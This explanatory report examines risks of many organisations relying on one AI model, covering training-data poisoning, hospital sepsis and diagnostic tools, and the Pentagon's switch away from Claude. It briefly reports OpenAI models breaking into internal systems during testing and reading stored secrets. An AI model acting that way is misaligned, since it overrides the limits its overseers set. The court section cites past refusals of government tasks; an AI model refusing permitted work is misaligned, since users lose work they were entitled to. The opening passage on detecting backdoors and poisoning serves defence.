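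Checking the training data may work better than questioning the finished model. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, another AI model picked out poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. Usually only the provider can run such a check. A customer can limit what a compromised model can do without knowing the trigger, for instance by requiring a person to approve risky commands.

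### Whether a few well-guarded providers are safer

There is a good security case for concentration. Unlike a hospital, a large provider can inspect a model's training data and employ a team to hunt for backdoors, and this work protects all its customers. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must plant the poison first, and the defender can then examine both the data and the model. Graf and colleagues similarly say that better protection in WordPress would block a lot of poison at once, because that publishing system runs 85% of the pages with comments that they found.

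Recent incidents cast doubt on how well AI companies guard their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the company's internal systems during testing and read 956 stored secrets, weeks after the first warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In October, criminals twice stole data from Fireworks, which supplies AI tools to more than 10,000 customers. They took access credentials and datasets, and the breaches also affected some customers of Notion, which used Fireworks, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026).

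These incidents are good evidence that intruders can get into suppliers that many organisations share, but weaker evidence of tampering. Fireworks reported stolen data, not altered models, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had changed its public models after OpenAI's agents broke in during the same July episode. The incidents do not show that providers are worse protected than hospitals, which also suffer break-ins.

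Suppose 200 hospitals each run their own system, and attackers have a 2% chance of corrupting each system in a given year. On average, they will corrupt four a year. If all the hospitals use one provider with a 0.1% chance, the average falls to 0.2 hospitals a year, but there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that an attacker reaches all 200. The shared provider is safer on average as long as its annual risk stays below 2%. That depends on whether its defences keep up with the stronger attackers drawn by its growing customer base.

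Commercial pressure may not be enough to make providers protect their models from tampering. Banerjee and Aarne note that an outage costs a provider revenue immediately, so it has a strong reason to prevent the next one. Hidden tampering costs it nothing until someone finds out. Customers also cannot easily reward companies with better security, because they often learn of a breach only when the company discloses it. Proposed incident-reporting duties are meant to reduce this problem.

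## Medical care and emergency services

Doctors have adopted language models faster than almost any earlier software for clinical decisions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) reports that 66% of American physicians use them. It also cites an industry estimate that more than 100 million Americans received care in 2025 from a physician who had used an AI tool made for clinicians. Neither figure measures dependence well, because a doctor who checks one drug interaction a month counts the same as one who consults a model about every patient.

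### Where the models are in use

Clinical notes and drug information are the most ordinary uses. "Scribe" software listens to a consultation and drafts the note, and other tools search guidelines and journals to answer a doctor's question with citations. In some places, software also helps with diagnosis in routine care. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which software offered clinicians a list of possible diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list 84.2% of the time and the top suggestion 60.9%. The clinicians could see the list before they decided, so these figures measure how often they agreed with the software, not how often either was right.

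More ambitious systems are still in trials. According to Inc. Russia, Google has tested its diagnostic system AMIE in real urgent-care visits while doctors watched live. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which consenting patients get standard care while its system makes recommendations in parallel. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that the company expects major deployments in 2027.

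Emergency call centres tried machine learning before foundation models existed. In a Copenhagen trial published in 2021, software analysed calls and alerted some dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who received alerts recognised 93.1% of the arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who did not, a difference that chance could explain. Companies now sell American 911 centres software that uses language models to transcribe and translate calls, or to answer non-emergency lines. Letting a model decide which ambulance to send would be a much bigger step, and human dispatchers generally still make that decision.

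Medical products sold under different brands can run on the same model, as office software can. A Spanish diagnostic assistant, for example, combines its own library of more than 1,000 clinical guidelines with OpenAI's GPT-4o and a smaller version of it.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of many hospitals using the same flawed medical model involves a statistical tool much simpler than a foundation model. Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, released the tool in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold. Early warning matters because each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Hundreds of hospitals installed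 the tool before outsiders had tested it properly.

Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published such a test in 2021. They checked the model's scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the patients an alert could have helped most.

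A common test of a sepsis prediction model is how often it scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The Michigan researchers found 63% for Epic's model, whereas Epic's fact sheet gave 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and got a similar figure, 65%, though results varied widely between hospitals.

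Later research suggests one reason for the gap. The model was right 87% of the time when researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when they counted only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. The researchers suspected that the model was partly picking up signs that doctors already thought the patient had sepsis. If so, it would do little to help doctors who had missed the disease.

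Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Each hospital trains it on its own patients' records, and it uses a newer international definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version at the same sites. False alarms remained common. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The right threshold also ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a setting copied from one hospital could produce too many or too few alerts at the next. The study did not measure whether the new version saved lives.

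The replacement spread slowly. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one, nearly three years after its successor came out. OpenAI, by contrast, rolled back GPT-4o for everyone in about a day. Local training slows replacement because each hospital has to do some of the work.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

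In most hospitals, the doctor who reads a model's answer is the safeguard against its errors. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving doctors bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

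| Doctors | Error rate with sound advice | Error rate with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 17.7% | 54.5% |
| AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, first-choice diagnosis | 9.5% | 23.9%, with errors in half the cases |

The Pakistani physicians had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Their result is an average that includes three cases with sound advice, which may be why it looks milder than the radiologists'. If they did as well as the other group on those three cases, their error rate on the cases with faulty advice was about 38%.

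Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of the difference is the lost benefit of a correct suggestion. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) used doctors' accuracy without AI as its baseline. Standard AI predictions with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Explaining the biased predictions did not prevent the drop. A badly biased model can therefore make a hospital's diagnoses less accurate than they would be with no model.

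Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a working system, built on Meta's Llama 4, whose errors were its own. Forty-six physicians answered 736 dermatology questions between them, first alone and then after seeing the system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The system led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

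When a doctor was right and the system was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the system's citations seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the citations themselves, so the link may not be purely causal. The result is still worrying for tools whose main selling point is that they cite their sources.

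Wrong AI advice rarely caused harm in one pathology trial, mainly because the model rarely erred. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), such advice turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one in just 12 of 5,264 readings, but the model was wrong in only 120. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's error, and in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. The pathologist had therefore been right in at most 39 of the readings the model got wrong, and changed to a wrong diagnosis in at least 31% of them. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors gave up a right answer in 35% of such cases. Doctors relying on a shared model would lose the protection of a low error rate when a new disease appeared.

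Doctors can also make the same mistake as a model without seeing its answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) covers 260 consultations that 13 Spanish family doctors held with simulated patients, with or without an AI assistant. One of the three researchers works for the assistant's maker. Access to the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. That difference was not statistically significant. But even the doctors who couldn't see the wrong suggestion matched it so often that they were far from an independent check on the assistant.

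A warning can help physicians avoid being misled by a model's errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians who saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw a note on ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three other models, each from a different family. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Because the researchers had planted the errors, the other three models were not particularly likely to make the same ones. Their ratings would probably help less with a natural mistake that models from several companies share.

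Doctors may also struggle to notice a model's most harmful accidental errors, because the advice often leaves something out. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases drawn from real requests for a specialist's opinion. Acting directly on the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a necessary test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst system's advice.

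In a randomised study by the same researchers, 101 American physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources. But they often left out the model's good recommendations, and many AI systems scored higher alone. Overtrust is therefore not the only problem, and telling doctors to be more sceptical could make them reject more good advice along with the bad.

### Lost skills

Doctors must be able to do the work unaided to catch a model's errors or carry on during an outage. The best-known evidence that this ability may fade comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without it afterwards.

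The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. Different patients may have come in the later months, or the doctors may have been busier. The study covered 19 experienced doctors over about six months, and the AI was a specialised image tool that highlights growths on a screen, so the results don't show that language models erode diagnostic reasoning in the same way. They are still a good reason to regularly measure how well doctors perform without AI.

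### How much better the models can be

Microsoft's study in *Science* in October 2026 suggests that refusing to use these systems could also lead to many more missed diagnoses. The company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that it solved 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials solved 36.1%. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

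UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the study did not include the specialists or teams who usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. The emergency comparison is more relevant to ordinary hospitals, but Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* describes its limits. The records covered only patients admitted to a hospital and left out those who went straight to intensive care. All questioning was in writing, and when a record had no answer to a question, another AI could make one up. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the official diagnosis in 13, so some answers counted as errors on both sides may have been right.

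None of this is likely to explain away a gap of more than 30 points, but it is unclear how much of that gap would remain with real patients, who forget things and contradict themselves.

Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt solved 78.9% of the hard cases, and Microsoft's agents added only about four percentage points. The agents made no significant improvement on the emergency cases. Microsoft also tried models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, but OpenAI's did best. Hospitals that want the most accurate diagnoses therefore have good reason to all choose the same model.

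### Fewer errors, but more of them shared

As in the earlier 200-hospital calculation, a model can reduce errors and still make hospitals more likely to err together. For a rough estimate of both effects using the emergency figures, suppose the same case turns up at ten hospitals. Doctors who are wrong 53.2% of the time, independently of each other, would misdiagnose it at 5.3 hospitals on average. A shared system that is wrong 19.7% of the time would misdiagnose it at about two on average. But the chance that all ten doctors are wrong is 0.532¹⁰, or about 0.2%. If the system gives every hospital the same answer, the chance that all ten are wrong is 19.7%, about a hundred times higher.

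For most illnesses, the lower total number of misdiagnoses matters more. Correctly diagnosing a rare cancer in one hospital does not help a patient with the same cancer in another. But when the cause is an infection or a contaminated drug, a hospital that gets the diagnosis right can warn the others.

The calculation exaggerates the contrast, since doctors in different hospitals learn from the same textbooks and find the same cases hard. If every doctor misdiagnosed the same 15% of cases, the chance of unanimous error would be at least 15% even without AI, and the shared system would be only slightly worse. The Spanish doctors tended to make the same mistakes as the assistant without being prompted by it, which suggests that some such overlap exists, but the averages from the Microsoft study can't show how large it is.

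### A hypothetical outbreak

In a hypothetical outbreak with invented numbers, a new virus reaches a region where 60 emergency departments use the same triage model. The virus causes vomiting and a mild fever for three days, then inflames the heart in 30% of patients. The model's training records contain no similar disease, so it rates the early cases as low-urgency stomach infections. Each department sees about 20 ordinary stomach infections and two cases of the new disease a day, and sends nearly all of these patients home. If the regional emergency line uses the same model, a patient who calls that night is again told that the illness is not urgent.

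Although local testing before installation could not have included a disease that did not yet exist, it could have shown how the model handles patients who fit no familiar pattern and whether it ever recommends a closer look. Wu and colleagues found that every model they tested did worse when they changed case details that should not have affected the advice, so a hospital has reason to run similar tests itself.

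Testing after installation would be more useful. Nurses could triage one in 20 patients, chosen at random, without seeing the model's rating. A single department's sample would include a case of the new disease only about once every ten days, but the region's combined sample would include six a day, so any pattern of disagreement with the model would show up in the regional data first.

Surveillance data could reveal the error even if no clinician suspected anything. If 2% of patients with ordinary stomach infections come back within a week and need admission, one department would normally see about three such returns a week, and seven during the outbreak. A single department could not rule out chance, because one or two of the 60 departments would have a week like that without an outbreak. Across the region, weekly returns would rise from about 168 to 420, which chance could not plausibly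 explain. The signal would take a week or more to appear, and by then the model would have assessed about 840 patients with the disease.

If the health authority relied on the diagnoses that the model suggested, it would see a 10% rise in stomach infections, which could pass for a bad season. Return visits, laboratory results and deaths would be more reliable evidence because they don't depend on the model's suggestions. Epic's first sepsis model had a weakness similar to that of the diagnosis counts, because it drew on data that already reflected the judgement it was supposed to check.

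Clinicians have the best chance of catching the error early. Suppose one in ten would find these patients odd when working without the model, so that 12 of the 120 new patients each day would raise a doctor's suspicion. If doctors deferred to the model as often as the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did, about eight of those 12 patients' doctors would stay suspicious. Only about four would if the model cited a genuine article on stomach infections that seemed to fit. The study's dermatology questions are a rough guide to a crowded emergency department, but four suspicious doctors a day could be enough if they ordered a blood test for heart damage and had someone outside their own hospital to tell.

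Once the authority recognised the disease, hospitals could stop using the model for patients with these symptoms and have nurses triage them instead. Other staff could trace the people already sent home.

COVID-19 has already disrupted a shared medical model, though by triggering too many alerts rather than too few. When the pandemic began, daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43% across 24 American hospitals, even though the hospitals had cut their patient numbers by 35%, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Alerts per patient therefore roughly doubled. The remaining patients were sicker, which explains part of the rise. Another part may have come from "dataset shift", a loss of accuracy when patients stop resembling those in the training data. Nurses at Michigan found the alerts unmanageable, and the hospital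 paused them. Staff notice a flood of false alarms within days, but missing alerts are harder for them to detect.

There appears to be no public record of a shared medical model causing mass casualties. The nearest candidate is the first Epic model, which missed most sepsis cases at Michigan while hundreds of other hospitals were using it. But the 2021 study counted missed cases and alerts, not deaths, and doctors recognised many of the patients the model missed. The lack of a documented disaster is only modestly reassuring, because a death from sepsis that the model missed looks like any other sepsis death.

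## The US military's reliance on one model and its replacement

The US military's use of Anthropic's Claude is the best-documented case of an organisation depending on one foundation model. Armed forces usually keep such arrangements secret, but a contract dispute in early 2026 led to two lawsuits that made emails, dates and internal memos public. The Pentagon then took about seven months to replace Claude, which gives a rough measure of how long it takes to switch from a model that many people already rely on.

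### One model on the classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That November, the data company Palantir announced that it would offer Claude on classified networks. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has also had Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security work. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top secret clearance.

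In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies, as Harris and Cho note. But in early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was still the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* The Pentagon was therefore far more dependent on one model than the number of contracts suggested.

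Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, later admitted that it had been a mistake, even apart from the dispute with Anthropic, for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He worried mainly that the model might fall behind its rivals and leave troops with an inferior tool.

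### What Maven and GenAI.mil do

Claude's most important military role was inside Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other data on a single map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the think tank CSIS, reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software marks possible targets. A user can then compare nearby aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack and watch the result in the same program. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. According to CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before.

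In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team of more than 2,000. If the Army no longer trains teams that large, it could not keep up the same pace manually.

Only part of Maven depends on a language model. Different software recognises objects in images, so Maven could still have done that without Claude. Claude let analysts ask questions in plain English, summarised documents, looked for patterns across thousands of detections and suggested courses of action. One anonymous official credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons.

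In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a separate web portal for unclassified work. More than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use it to draft plans, policies and other routine documents. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. Officials planned to add Claude but dropped the idea because of the dispute, so GenAI.mil never depended on Anthropic.

### Why a model is hard to remove

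Suppose an analyst asks Maven which vehicles near a bridge moved overnight. The software has to check which data she may see, fetch the relevant records, combine her question with standing instructions and send everything to a copy of the model inside the classified network. It may then pass the answer to another step, such as drafting a report. Changing the model can disrupt every stage.

A replacement model first needs accreditation, which is official permission to handle data at a given level of secrecy. Accreditation for classified data normally takes 18 months or longer, but the start-up EdgeRunner AI told Military Times that the military had offered to get it through in three months. This was an offer to one company, not a completed review, but it suggests that much of the usual delay comes from procedure, which leaders can shorten in an emergency if they accept the risk of a less thorough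 check.

Prompts and workflows built around the old model are a less visible obstacle to replacing it. Palantir had built many of Maven's with Claude, and one person familiar with the work said the company would have to rebuild parts of its software, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models themselves was simple. Both accounts can be true, because installing a new model is much easier than making sure that everything built around the old one still works.

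Users also have to adapt to a new model. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that the number later reached roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that it doubles every six months. People who have used Claude for months know which requests it handles badly and which answers need checking. Kahn worries that they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Automation bias could therefore be worst just after a switch, when the organisation may think the switch has made it safer.

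### The dispute over permitted uses

In autumn 2025, during the talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most but kept two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its terms already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

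Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

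The Pentagon denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic prohibited. Spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It objected to a company making the decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems and that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, MeriTalk reports.

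Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, supports the Pentagon on practical grounds, arguing that commanders cannot be certain what they will be able to do with a critical technology if its supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael later added that the military's supply chain includes many weapons developers, who could not do their work under Anthropic's terms.

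Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so the contract could not have stopped an operation midway. It could still have caused problems later, for example if Anthropic had accused the Pentagon of a breach and refused to supply the next version. That would be a serious threat to a military with only one model, but a modest one if it had three. Much of the danger the Pentagon saw in Anthropic's terms therefore came from the Pentagon's lack of an alternative.

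### The order of 27 February

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would have implied that the military could not do without a model he was also threatening to exclude as a security risk.

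Anthropic refused. On 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. In early March, the Pentagon formally made two designations under separate laws.

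The military kept relying on Anthropic's Claude models to support operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by banning contractors from using the company while requiring it to supply Claude for up to six more months. This argument had mixed success in court, but the contradiction is good evidence of dependence. The Pentagon still needed a model it had just declared a threat to national security because it had no replacement ready.

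### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March.

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early decision | Blocked temporarily on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
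| Main ruling | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld, two votes to one, on 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, denied the company a fair process beforehand, and exceeded its legal powers. The government's entire justification was in a four-page memorandum. It relied heavily on the claim, which the government later abandoned, that Anthropic could secretly reach into its models after delivery. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic straight after banning it, and was still discussing using its Mythos model in sensitive work. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its own supplier.

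The D.C. Circuit gave the government much more latitude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that balancing the risks of new technology was the defense secretary's responsibility, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority required no sign of malice. It was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory issue updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges also cited Claude's past refusals of government tasks, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The California record describes one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version.

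Every company that trains a model and supplies updates has the kind of influence that worried the D.C. Circuit. The court's ruling is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was more dangerous than its competitors, but it accurately describes a risk of relying on any outside provider. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the same reasoning could apply to other American companies whose terms conflict with military needs.

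For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the broader ban on doing any business with Anthropic is no longer in force. National Law Review advises contractors to look for indirect uses of Claude as well.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse bases the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, a small sample. Even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon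 would not have to buy Claude again.

### How long the switch took

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 February | The president allows the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude |
| 1 May | Eight companies have agreed to supply AI models and services for classified systems |
| 31 August | ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini on GenAI.mil |
| 10 September | Michael says that about 90% of the move is complete |
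| Early October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Michael's 90% figure was a spoken estimate for the military's classified systems, and it is unclear whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. He said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", so Maven, the most prominent part, was evidently not the slowest to move. The last 10% was due to move by the end of September. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* quotes a spokesperson confirming soon afterwards that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

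In November, Michael gave a narrower answer when asked on CNBC whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker, he said it was not using Claude for war or supply-chain activities, or for the things Anthropic refused to do. He did not rule out other uses. In May he had treated Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and repairing software vulnerabilities, as a separate matter for the whole government. The Pentagon may therefore have replaced Claude in Maven while keeping Anthropic's help with cybersecurity.

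The additions to GenAI.mil show how slowly the Pentagon can add a model even for unclassified work, although they were not part of this migration, since Claude had never been on the portal. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon, but both took almost nine months to arrive. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both models had to meet the standard for sensitive but unclassified data.

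Most organisations would probably need more than seven months to replace a model they relied on. The Pentagon already had contracts with three other AI companies, and its leaders could speed up security reviews. Most importantly, it could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, customers had no transition period. A hospital that lost its main model overnight would have to work without it for the months it took to prepare a replacement.

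### Whether the replacement is good enough

Michael called the change a success, saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. He gave no test scores or user survey to support this, and he had reason to praise the result because he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and ordered much of the change.

One official was much more critical of the military's tools, telling Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed missing features rather than a weaker model, complaining that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents, connect to other software or work inside email. Other users may have had more features, since the GenAI.mil task force was training sailors to build agents in July. Any limits of the portal itself would have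 applied to Claude too.

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) doubts that the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement. It cites reports that the Pentagon was relying more broadly on OpenAI but struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The reports of that struggle date from March, only weeks after the order, and Michael's September figures suggest that the Pentagon has since overcome most of it. The doubt about quality is harder to dismiss, because the Pentagon has published no comparison of how accurately analysts work with the old and new models. Outsiders have only Michael's word that the replacements are as good.

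Changing suppliers may not resolve the original disagreement. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting and at first accepted the Pentagon's terms. Scientific American reports that after a backlash from its staff and the public, OpenAI hastily added limits on surveillance similar to those Anthropic had wanted. Toh and Mullins think the newer agreements appear to give the Pentagon more control. But a supplier's staff and customers can still pressure it after it has signed.

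### Has the dependence fallen or moved?

The Pentagon now depends less on any one model company. If OpenAI withdrew tomorrow, Maven's users could probably turn to Grok, and staff on GenAI.mil would still have Gemini. In February, the military had no alternative model on its classified networks. Having more than one supplier protects it mainly against a company withdrawing access, and less reliably against outages and errors that the models share.

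Counting suppliers again overstates the improvement. In a commentary for Federal News Network, Roslyn Layton describes what the Pentagon expects from each of the eight companies in the May agreements. OpenAI and Google supply leading models, and Reflection supplies open-weight ones. Nvidia provides chips and computing hardware, while Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon run systems at scale. SpaceX provides communications, though it also has Grok. Companies in different roles can't replace one another, so the military couldn't turn to Nvidia if it lost OpenAI. In a dispute with SpaceX, it could lose a model and a communications network at the same time.

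Layton argues that using several suppliers gives the Pentagon bargaining power and keeps any one company from becoming indispensable, but makes integration harder. The argument is plausible for the models but less convincing for Palantir, whose position grew stronger while Anthropic's collapsed. On 9 March, the day Anthropic sued, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo making Maven a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that Maven was already used by every US combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or a major military function. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 financial year.

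Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns Maven and the military pays to license it, although taxpayers helped fund its development. Replacing Maven would be much harder than replacing Claude, because Palantir's software connects the data sources, contains the workflows and provides the screens that tens of thousands of people have learned to use. The new models could use connections that Palantir had already built, which made the change of model easier but meant that the Pentagon escaped its dependence on Anthropic partly by relying more heavily on Palantir.

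The military may be similarly dependent on its cloud companies. Toh and Mullins warn that it sometimes relies so heavily on one vendor that it has little freedom to switch. They cite a US Navy system that would have to be rebuilt to leave Microsoft's cloud. Public sources do not show which data centres host each of the new classified models, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these models a single failure could stop.

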